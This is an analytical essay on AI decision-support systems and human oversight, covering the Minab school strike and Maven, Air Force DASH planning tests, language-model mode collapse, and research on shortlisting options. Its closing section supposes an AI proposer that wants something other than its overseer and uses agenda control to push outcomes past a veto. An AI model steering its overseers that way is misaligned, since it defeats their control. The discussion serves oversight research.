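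In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the finding as an indiscriminate attack caused by a reckless failure to verify the target, and thinks the mission could have argued its case more fully. The US State Department said the report was not credible. An earlier Just Security analysis concluded that such an error would probably fall short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, because nobody seemed to have known that the building was a school. The analysis also notes that the law defines a military target by the circumstances "ruling at the time", which means that a target's status can expire.

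### How much of this was AI

The campaign relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a data-fusion and decision-support program. It combines information from surveillance, sensors, logistics and intelligence into a single display for commanders. According to the Post, as the military planned for Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Part of it ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Albergotti compares the result to a takeaway menu of recommended sites to strike. Maven runs on Gotham, another Palantir platform, so the Foundry documentation is a guide to how such products work but does not show how the military structured its target records.

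In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people. They said the compound had probably been on a list that analysts had built up over decades, and that those analysts had missed the changes or failed to record them. Maven's AI, they said, was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets, and the compound had stood in the same place for years. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school. A former senior defence official similarly warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved.

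Bloomberg's reporting later in the year suggested otherwise. In September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). In October, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and had found an overreliance on AI. It also reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding the investigation back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

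These accounts can be reconciled. Albergotti's sources were mostly explaining the origin of the wrong label, which people created years before anyone used Maven on it. Bloomberg's sources were explaining why the label remained until the strike. Just Security had already raised the possibility that both were true: AI did not create the error but may have "laundered" it by making an old entry look as if it had been carefully analyzed.

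The meaning of "overreliance" here is still unclear. Maven might have recommended the school, moved it up the list, or only displayed an entry that planners had already chosen. The unpublished report presumably covers this. The anonymous officials on both sides also had reasons to prefer their version, since blaming analysts protects the software and its buyers, and blaming the software deflects some criticism from commanders. The evidence for the outdated record is much stronger because it comes from several outlets and matches satellite images that anyone can check.

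Even if AI was never used on this entry, it may have contributed by speeding up the campaign. O'Connor reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that, at that speed and scale, older targets may not have had an up-to-date check. A planning staff that could prepare only fifty strikes a day would probably have checked each one more carefully, and might not have reached the school on the first morning.

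Targeting errors caused by outdated data are older than AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that none of the databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location. The embassy had moved a few years earlier, and because all the databases were out of date, checking one against another did not reveal the mistake.

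There is also little evidence that AI would have done better. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) argues that no evidence shows that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It describes a night in Syria in 2019 when Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim. Maven showed the commander the vehicle, but the commander also needed to know who was inside.

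### What a better schema would have changed

Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. The system therefore had some way of dealing with schools, and a new category would not have saved this one because the error was in the building's entry.

A rule about dates might have helped more. Palantir's action types can include checks that an edit must pass before it takes effect, and a target database could in principle work the same way. It could block approval of a strike on a building unless an analyst had confirmed the building's use from recent images within the past 90 days. The Minab entry would have failed that check, and someone would have had to look at the site or deliberately override the rule.

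Rechecking would take a lot of work, because a list compiled over decades must contain many entries that would fail on the same day. There may not be enough analysts to do it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Tired staff with thousands of entries to confirm might confirm them without checking. Even so, each false confirmation would have a name and a date beside it, and that alone might make people more careful.

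The most direct fix would have been to connect the analyst's tool to the target database, so that the 2019 note appeared beside the entry it contradicted. The designers would still have had to decide what happens when two records disagree, since analysts' notes are sometimes wrong too. When a building may be full of children, the sensible rule is to put the target on hold until a person has determined which record is right.

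Some targeting experts want software to look for such contradictions by comparing each target with public services such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a human to review. This seems the most promising fix, because it doesn't depend on someone noticing the problem first. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings. Such checks would raise false alarms, especially in towns where military and civilian buildings stand side by side, but reviewing a few hundred extra photographs is a small burden compared with the harm of a strike on a school. The checks would also let AI show overseers something the official record left out.

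None of these changes would have made senior officers listen to warnings. If CNN's sources are right, people had already said that the intelligence needed checking, and a red label on a screen is easier to ignore than a colleague. The changes also wouldn't make an organisation learn from its errors. CNN reported in July, according to Crust News, that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review after the strike. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies more in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than in whether a human or a machine decides. He added that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

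The data may have lacked a field after all, at a higher level than any single building. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems mainly serve to produce as many valuable military targets as possible and do not address whether hitting more of them brings victory. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. A target database holds locations to strike, so a commander who wants to consider a ceasefire offer has to look elsewhere.

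## Option lists written by language models and planning software

The Minab school was on a list of targets that analysts had probably built up over decades. Newer software can write options itself, without anyone entering them beforehand. A language model can write a discharge plan, and planning software can plan an airstrike using the available aircraft, weapons and routes.

Option lists written by software could help overseers a great deal, since the students in the Oklahoma experiments came up with only two or three good actions each. But software can also repeat the same few plans, and then a long list adds little to what the overseer considers.

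### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, which compared AI planning tools with military staff. In DASH-2, the staff and the tools each planned strikes on a given list of targets using the available aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The tools produced about 400 times as many plans per minute, but not all of their plans would have worked.

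Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that picked a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such a plan looks normal, and an officer has to know both the weather and the sensor to catch the mistake.

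In the Air Force's own, more upbeat account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley writes that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need about 50 minutes to read one company's solutions to one problem.

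The software did better in DASH-3. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's plans. People typically took around 19 minutes, and the AI systems took less than one.

These are the service's own figures, and they compare the best of several AI tools with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, added more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel, and put them under time pressure. Everyone got about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company with the best tool reworked every spreadsheet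 and all the written guidance so its software could use them.

So 48% is probably a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do at familiar work. But real staff face unfamiliar problems under pressure, and a tool that doubled the share of workable plans in those conditions would be valuable. It is less clear how well the tool would do if nobody had tidied up the briefing first.

*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later event in the DASH series. After that event, the Air Force Research Laboratory's DASH lead said that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources. An officer could use them to look for plans the software had missed, or could simply approve more plans.

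### Different plans or variations on one plan

A long list of plans can still offer a narrow choice. If planning software can pick from five aircraft, five weapons, four routes and three launch times, it can write 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 300 plans, all of them airstrikes on the same target. Three plans from human staff could offer a wider choice if one was an airstrike, another was to jam the enemy's radar, and the third was to wait until the target had left town.

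The task in DASH-2 encouraged variations. Henley describes it as finding the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Every solution to that problem destroys the target, so none of the 6,000 solutions could be to leave it alone.

Variations are still useful. In Ohlund's example, a bomber can approach from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling or other support. A commander who already has those versions can switch quickly if one route closes. DASH-3 may also have shown some participants new kinds of options. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, would have been unlikely to think of a good jamming plan alone.

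The Air Force could find out how many different approaches the plans cover by grouping them by general approach, as the Oklahoma researchers did with parking ideas, and counting the groups. The number of plans and the share that work don't measure this.

### Why language models repeat themselves

Language models have a more specific problem called mode collapse. They keep giving a few typical answers even when many others would be just as good. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model several times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three stories they print, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold.

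Their explanation starts with how companies train these models. A base model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Later, people rate or compare answers, and the company trains the model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better, because people find it easier to read and tend to trust it more. They write the score an answer receives, leaving out random noise, as:

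score = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

Here α measures how much raters favour familiar text. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of the training is a model in which:

new probability is proportional to (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. This leaves each answer's old probability raised to a power, which is above one if raters favour familiar text at all. Once these values are rescaled to add up to one, likely answers become more likely and rare answers rarer.

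Suppose a base model would suggest one of three equally good discharge plans, and α is twice β, so the power is three:

| Plan | Before | Cubed | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a drug dose | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| Extra clinic appointment | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| Home visit | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

If the software fills a menu by asking the model for one plan three separate times, the chance that the home visit never appears rises from 51% to 86%. *PRISM* (2026) describes the more general problem that repeated samples produce similar answers, which makes rare but stronger ones harder to find.

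If raters could see that the home visit was better, the quality factor would raise its probability again, perhaps by a lot. This correction fails when raters can't tell the difference, and someone comparing two sensible-looking discharge plans on a screen often couldn't.

To test for this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, where both answers in each pair had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. This is decent evidence of the bias, but familiar wording may also be clearer, in which case the raters were partly rewarding real quality.

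Rater bias also can't explain all of the lost diversity. Zhang and colleagues scored the diversity of poems from one family of models at different stages of training. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, then to 10.8% after training on preferences. More than two thirds of the loss came before the preference stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed another family, Olmo 3, and found that the same training method led to different losses depending on the training data. It also found that the loss was in the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and did not come from having the models write out their reasoning before answering.

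### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. For example, instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with the probability of each. A collapsed model still gives the most typical response, but the most typical response to a request for a range of answers is a varied list. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%, which produces more unusual ones.

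In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. Decision-support software would usually ask for a list anyway, so a plain list is the fairer comparison. Human raters scored pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
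| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list produced nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. In one test on simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

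The useful step may simply be to ask for several options at once, which takes almost no effort. But a discharge plan may be unusual because it is dangerous, whereas a surprising poem is often a good one. Zhang and colleagues found that their method did not reduce factual accuracy or safety, but someone would still have to check the unusual plans.

### Whether a second model adds anything

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an overseer who tries a different company's model will find few new options. In the study, 25 language models each answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times, and software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82.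 Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to fall into two groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). In one set of the original team's data, 90.2% of the answers compared time to a river, 3.3% compared it to weaving, and the rest made dozens of other comparisons. In new answers from 15 more recent models, the river's share was still 80.5%, though people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus.

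Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which score close to 0.1, as their baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor can easily score 0.7, about the median for pairs with different ideas. A score of 0.75 between two models' answers is therefore weak evidence that they share an idea. Some of the effect remains, since pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also acknowledges that its comparison with unrelated requests is not a matched baseline.

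Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model to work out what most models would write and then do something else. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers also ran a small pilot with paid online workers to see how varied people's metaphors are, but dropped it because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

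Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, did have human answers to compare with. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, phone slogans and new uses for everyday objects. Their measure is a ratio. If κ is how much two answers overlap on average, from 0 to 1, then:

ρ = (1 − κ for the model) / (1 − κ for people)

A score of 1 means that a model's output is as varied as people's. Every model scored below 1 on every task, and the lowest score was 0.179, for GPT-5.4's slogans.

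Azad and Baten also grouped the answers for everyday objects by underlying idea, so that two ways of describing a doorstop counted as one. Their results therefore bear on whether options differ in kind or only in detail. The models scored between 0.715 and 0.938 on this measure, but the ratio can make them look closer to human than they are. If two people named the same use 5% of the time, GPT-5.4's score of 0.866 would mean that two of its answers matched about 18% of the time, more than three times as often.

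Azad and Baten also had the models answer in the role of people with 32 different personality profiles. This raised the score in eight of nine cases, including from 0.673 to 0.960 for Claude's slogans. Using one model in several ways may therefore add more variety than using several models in the same way, though these were slogans, not treatment plans.

### Better ideas that resemble each other

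In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some writers see story ideas from a language model. According to the summary in *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the ideas made individual stories more novel and useful, and helped the least creative writers most, but the stories that drew on them were more alike. The same paper describes a crowdsourcing contest in which people working alone found more novel solutions, while solutions made with AI scored higher on feasibility and value. The similarity among the stories fits a comparison of essays cited in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), in which each human essay added roughly two to eight times as much variety to the whole collection as a GPT-4 essay did.

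Later work shows that the stage at which AI comes in matters. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked people to write metaphors in English. Some worked alone, some got metaphors from an AI, and some thought of their own metaphor before the AI helped them explain it. Dong and Yakura then measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others, so a higher number means less variety:

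| Writers | No AI | AI supplies the idea | AI refines the writer's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became clearly less varied only when the AI supplied the idea. When it refined people's own ideas, their explanations grew more alike, but the metaphors stayed about as varied as before. The differences were modest on a similarity scale, and the task had no medical stakes. Still, the results suggest that a doctor who drafts a plan before looking at the software's plans is more likely to keep an unusual idea.

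Independent raters generally scored metaphors higher when the AI had supplied the idea, so each writer benefits from using the AI's ideas, even though doing so makes the group's work more alike. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that variety falls further as more people use the same AI agent, and that more varied agents help preserve it.

For many decisions, it is fine if everyone chooses the same option. If one discharge plan is the best for most heart-failure patients, every doctor in the region should choose it. The problem arises when every doctor misses the same option. As long as a few doctors order home visits, somebody can notice that their patients stay out of hospital, but nobody may find out if all the doctors work from the same three plans and none of those includes home visits.

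The strongest evidence that language models can widen a search comes from product design, where a company needs only one very good idea. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas from students and from GPT-4 for products that college students might buy for under $50. Potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each product. The AI's ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to be in the top 10%. Having an AI rewrite the human ideas in its own style did not meaningfully change their scores, so writing style doesn't explain the gap.

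The AI's ideas were also less varied, but Terwiesch and colleagues found ways to recover most of the lost variety. Newer models did better, and so did pooling ideas from several companies' models, a more hopeful result than *Artificial Hivemind* would suggest. Generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 brought coverage of the possibilities close to the human level, although the AI still had trouble reaching some areas that people had explored. A company can test dozens of cheap product ideas on customers, but a doctor with a patient waiting can't read 1,000 discharge plans. Something has to shorten the list first, and that step may remove the unusual plans.

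### When an AI agent asks the user to choose

AI agents that carry out long tasks also write lists of options for their users. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, can draft a plan and wait for approval before it changes any files. It can also ask multiple-choice questions and let the user type a different answer.

Suppose a clinic manager asks an agent to build something to reduce missed appointments. The agent asks whether to send reminders by text message, email or an app. These options are reasonable, but they all assume that patients forget. If many patients miss early appointments because the first bus arrives at half past nine, opening later would help more. The manager could type in that option, but the survey experiments on lists suggest that few people would. If the agent instead presents a finished plan for a reminder system, the manager sees only one option, and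 the easiest responses are to approve it or ask for small changes.

Asking is still better than choosing silently. An agent that chose text messages without asking would have made the same assumption about forgetful patients, and the manager might not have noticed until the system was running. A question at least gives the manager a moment to think about it, and the manager may mention something useful, such as that many older patients don't use the app.

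How often users accept an agent's options would not show which of these effects is stronger, for the same reason that a high approval rate reveals little about the hospital's doctors. A developer could learn more by asking a random half of users the question without showing them any options, then comparing their answers with the list. If many of them wanted something the list left out, a high acceptance rate would be a reason to worry.

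## Shortlists that remove options before the overseer sees them

Many decision-support systems shorten the list of options before a person sees it, because software can generate more plans than anyone has time to read. Researchers call a shortlist of things to do an action set, and a shortlist of possible answers, such as diagnoses, a prediction set. The software has scored the options it leaves out, unlike options that have no code in the system. This makes shortlists easier to study, because researchers can vary how many options the software removes and measure how well people choose from the rest. In some experiments, people have chosen better from fewer options.

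### Keeping whatever is close to the best

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested a rule with one adjustable number. An AI first scores every available action. The software rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then keeps every action that comes within a margin, ε, of the best, and the person has to pick one of those:

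keep an action if its score + a small random boost ≥ 1 − ε

With four actions, the rule works like this:

| Score | ε = 0.1 (cut-off 0.90) | ε = 0.4 (cut-off 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Kept | Kept |
| 0.95 | Kept | Kept |
| 0.70 | Removed | Kept |
| 0 | Removed | Removed |

The person can choose any action when ε is 1, but is normally left with only the top action when ε is 0.

The random boost averaged less than 0.01 in the experiment, so it would almost never change a case like this one. It is there to make ε easier to tune. Without it, a tiny change in ε could suddenly remove the same action every time it came up. The boost makes the chance of removal rise gradually instead, and Straitouri and colleagues prove that people's average results then change gradually too. Designers can therefore try a few widely spaced values of ε, drop the ranges that do clearly worse, and search the rest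 more finely.

Because of the rescaling, the shortlist can leave out options that are barely worse than the best one. For example, four discharge plans might have an 81%, 80.8%, 79.8% and 77% chance of keeping a patient out of hospital. Rescaled, they score 1.00, 0.95, 0.70 and 0, so an ε of 0.1 removes the third plan even though its chance is only 1.2 percentage points lower than the first plan's. Plans with chances of 80%, 76%, 56% and 0% get the same scores, but there the third plan is 24 points worse than the first and should be removed. A doctor who sees only the shortlist can't tell whether the third plan was barely worse or much worse.

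### The wildfire game

Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online to play 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. On each turn the player put out one burning square, and then the fire spread at random. Each healthy square had between one and nine trees, which showed how easily it would catch fire. A square with five trees, for example, had a 50% chance of catching fire from each burning neighbour. Players aimed to keep as many squares healthy as possible by the time the fire died out.

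The AI had trained on 150,000 games. It scored the burning squares on every turn, and the software faded out those outside the margin so that players couldn't click on them. The researchers tried values of ε from 0 to 1, with 400 games for each.

Players did best when ε was around 0.1. With that shortlist, they performed 29.65% better than players without help and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone, so the pairing met the test of complementarity.

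If unaided players lost 50 squares in a typical game, the two percentages would mean that the AI alone lost about 36 and players with the shortlist about 35. Nearly all of the improvement over unaided play therefore came from the AI. The players did add something, but the figure may slightly overstate their contribution, because the best of about forty settings usually comes out ahead partly by luck.

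The best setting of ε should also do at least as well on average as either the person or the AI alone, because ε = 1 leaves the decision entirely to the person and ε = 0 leaves it almost entirely to the AI. If people added nothing, ε = 0 would do best in the tests, and the designers would find out.

### Why it can help to be stuck with the list

Most decision-support systems recommend an option and let the person decide whether to follow it. That works well only if people can tell when the AI is wrong, and they often can't. A forced shortlist doesn't require them to, because the AI removes the moves it scores low and the player chooses among moves it scored almost equally. The players and the AI apparently saw the same board, so private information doesn't explain the players' advantage. Perhaps they were better at choosing between moves with similar scores. Straitouri and colleagues say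 the causes need more study and that results from a toy game may not generalise.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), directly tested restricting people to a shortlist. In it, 2,751 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as animals and vehicles. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and an image classifier about 85%. The researchers used the classifier to make shortlists of likely labels.

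They set the length of the shortlists with a method called conformal prediction. The software first runs the classifier on 120 images whose correct labels are known and records the classifier's confidence in each correct label. It then sets a confidence cut-off that would have kept the correct label on the list in, say, 95% of those cases. The cut-off should keep the correct label about as often for new images. A stricter cut-off gives shorter lists, which are easier to choose from but leave out the correct label more often.

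In the strict version of the experiment, people had to choose from the list. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and pick any remaining label. People were more accurate with the strict version across the whole range of settings worth using, even though the lenient version let them choose the correct label when the list omitted it.

If 95 lists in 100 contain the right answer, a person who rejects the list at random and chooses something else will be wrong at least 95% of those times. Rejecting the list helps only if people can recognise the five lists that lack the right answer, and a distorted photograph probably gives them little evidence for that.

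This seems to clash with the survey experiments, where inviting people to name something else brought back too few of the missing answers. But the value of letting people go outside the list depends on how often the list is wrong and on what they know. All 16 labels were known in advance, and the classifier was seldom badly wrong. A list of discharge plans may lack the best plan far more often, and a doctor who has heard about the biscuit tin has a specific reason to look beyond the list. The people labelling photographs were ordinary online workers, although the paper calls them experts. A specialist might judge better when to click "Other".

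Restrictions of this kind are already common in aviation. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez mention automated systems that prevent pilots from taking certain actions, and few passengers would want these systems removed.

### When the right option scored 0.70

In the wildfire game, the AI had a good view of the fire. The theory behind the rule also covers an AI that has less information than the person, and the 2025 paper gives a doctor's conversations with patients as an example of information that is hard to put into numbers.

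Suppose the hospital has now added a code for home visits. For the woman with heart failure, a higher dose scores 1.00, an extra clinic appointment 0.95, a home visit 0.70 and no follow-up 0. The 0.70 may be a fair score for the average patient with her record. A doctor who knows about the loose pills can see that a home visit is best for this patient, but an ε of 0.1 has already removed it from the shortlist.

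Raising ε to 0.4 would bring back the home visit, but also the third-best option for hundreds of other patients, and some tired doctors would choose it when they shouldn't. Designers who set ε to get the best average result will accept some cases like hers. Straitouri and colleagues suggest letting ε vary with the situation. That could help if the software can identify the situations where it tends to miss something, but it still couldn't take the biscuit tin into account.

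Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, worked out how to count such cases. They define counterfactual harm as what happens when a person who would have been right alone is wrong because of the system. If 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then for each case:

harm = the larger of 0 and (result alone − result with the shortlist)

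The average over all cases is the system's rate of harm. A person who would have been wrong anyway can't be harmed in this sense, and helping one patient doesn't cancel out harm to another.

Suppose doctors working alone make the right diagnosis in 770 of 1,000 cases. With a shortlist, they get 100 of the other 230 right, but they get 30 cases wrong that they would have got right alone, because the list leaves out the correct diagnosis. Accuracy rises from 77% to 84%, and the rate of harm is 3%. Most hospitals would want that system, and most patients should too if they don't know whether it will help or harm them. But a report that gave only the rise in accuracy would leave out the 30 patients who were worse off.

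A doctor can decide a case for the first time only once, either with the list or without it. The researchers get around this by assuming that shortening a list never turns a right choice into a wrong one as long as the right answer stays on it. Under that assumption, a list does harm only when it omits the right answer and the doctor would have chosen that answer without the list. Before switching the system on, a hospital could calculate how often this would happen from records of what its doctors decided alone.

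No experiment can check this assumption for individual decisions. Experiments can test the weaker assumption that, on average, people are at least as likely to be right with a shorter list if it contains the right answer. This held in the photograph experiment except for very easy images. But the weaker assumption gives only a range for the rate of harm. If the list contained the right diagnosis in 200 of the 230 cases that the doctors got wrong without it, the rate could be anywhere from 3% to 23%. According to the paper, the range is often wide.

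Under the stronger assumption, designers can set a cap on harm and let the method work out how short the lists may be. It accepts a setting only if:

(harmed cases in the trial + 1) ÷ (cases in the trial + 1) ≤ the cap

In a trial of 120 cases, a 5% cap allows at most five harmed cases and a 1% cap allows none, so designers have to be cautious when the trial is small.

In tests of the method on photo-labelling data, every setting that narrowed the choice caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded the 1% cap. Designers who want less harm therefore have to use longer lists and accept more ordinary mistakes.

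If harm is measured against what the same person would have done alone, removing a home visit from the list counts as harmless when the doctor would never have thought of it. A shortlist will therefore look safest where people overlook the most options, as the Oklahoma students did with parking. The measure also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, and a cap on the average rate of harm could hide a much higher rate in some groups, such as patients who speak little English.

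### One, two, four or six buttons

People may feel differently about a decision when software has narrowed their options, and that matters if the overseer is there to take responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of the drone flying itself. Near the end of each, something went wrong, such as a strong wind or a failing battery, and the person had seven seconds to choose one of six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately.

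Everyone saw all six actions, but an AI had supposedly greyed out the unsuitable ones. Depending on the group, people could select six, four, two or one. In each of the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and it was always selectable.

The group with one selectable action decided faster and more accurately than each of the other groups. This was inevitable, because the only action they could select was always correct. More surprisingly, people with two selectable actions did not do significantly better overall than people with all six.

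The way the researchers chose the options probably explains much of this. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, explains that the wrong actions they left in were those people had most often chosen in a previous study. The ones they greyed out were therefore mostly actions that few people would have picked anyway, so removing them wouldn't help much. A more detailed analysis in the same report found that people with six options started out about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two but had almost caught up by the ninth round, so fewer options may mainly help beginners.

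In the tenth round, the researchers made every action lead to a crash, then asked people how much they agreed that they were responsible for it. People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and known less about it. Answers did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six options.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove poor options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But nobody could have saved the drone in that last round, and people with two useless options still felt more responsible than people with one. The feeling therefore seems to depend more on having had a choice than on having had any control. A designer could apparently get overseers to accept the blame for a system's failures by adding a second useless option,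 though the 2026 paper does warn against such "pseudo-choices".

The 2024 report found that people with one option also felt less autonomous, and that the gap widened over the session. They found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did. Among people who had a choice, decisions were about five percentage points better for each additional point of felt autonomy on a seven-point scale. Faas and colleagues take this as a reason to care about motivation, but making good decisions could instead cause people to feel autonomous, because someone who keeps saving the drone will feel more in control. It is also hard to know how well results from ten short videos apply to a job that someone does for years.

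People could also reject all the actions, but they did so in less than 2% of the 2,800 decisions. The paper's discussion gives 44 refusals, while its counts for the four groups add up to 50. Refusing could not save the drone, so people hardly ever had a reason to do it, and the low rate doesn't show that they were too compliant.

### When the proposer wants something else

In all of these experiments, the AI was trying to achieve what the person wanted. A right to refuse should matter more when the AI isn't trying to do that, but political economists have known for decades that such a right can be surprisingly weak.

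*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) is about local votes on public spending in the United States. In many places a school board or department proposes a budget, and voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the agenda setter, who writes the proposal, wants to spend more than the typical voter does.

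The idea works the same way with a single overseer. Let the options be points on a line from 0 to 10, which might stand for how much treatment a patient gets. The overseer wants 5, the present state is 2, and the proposer wants 9. The overseer prefers whatever is closer to 5. Since the present state is 3 steps away, anything from 2 to 8 is at least as good. The proposer therefore offers 8, and the overseer accepts it. (Strictly, 8 is exactly as good as 2, but an offer of 7.9 would settle the matter.)

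The overseer in this example is fully informed and makes no mistake, but the result is as far from what the overseer wanted as the starting point was, on the opposite side. If the overseer could amend the proposal, the result would be 5.

How much the proposer can get depends on what happens after a refusal:

| Present state | What the overseer accepts | What the proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 9 |
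| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| 5 | Only 5 | Nothing new |

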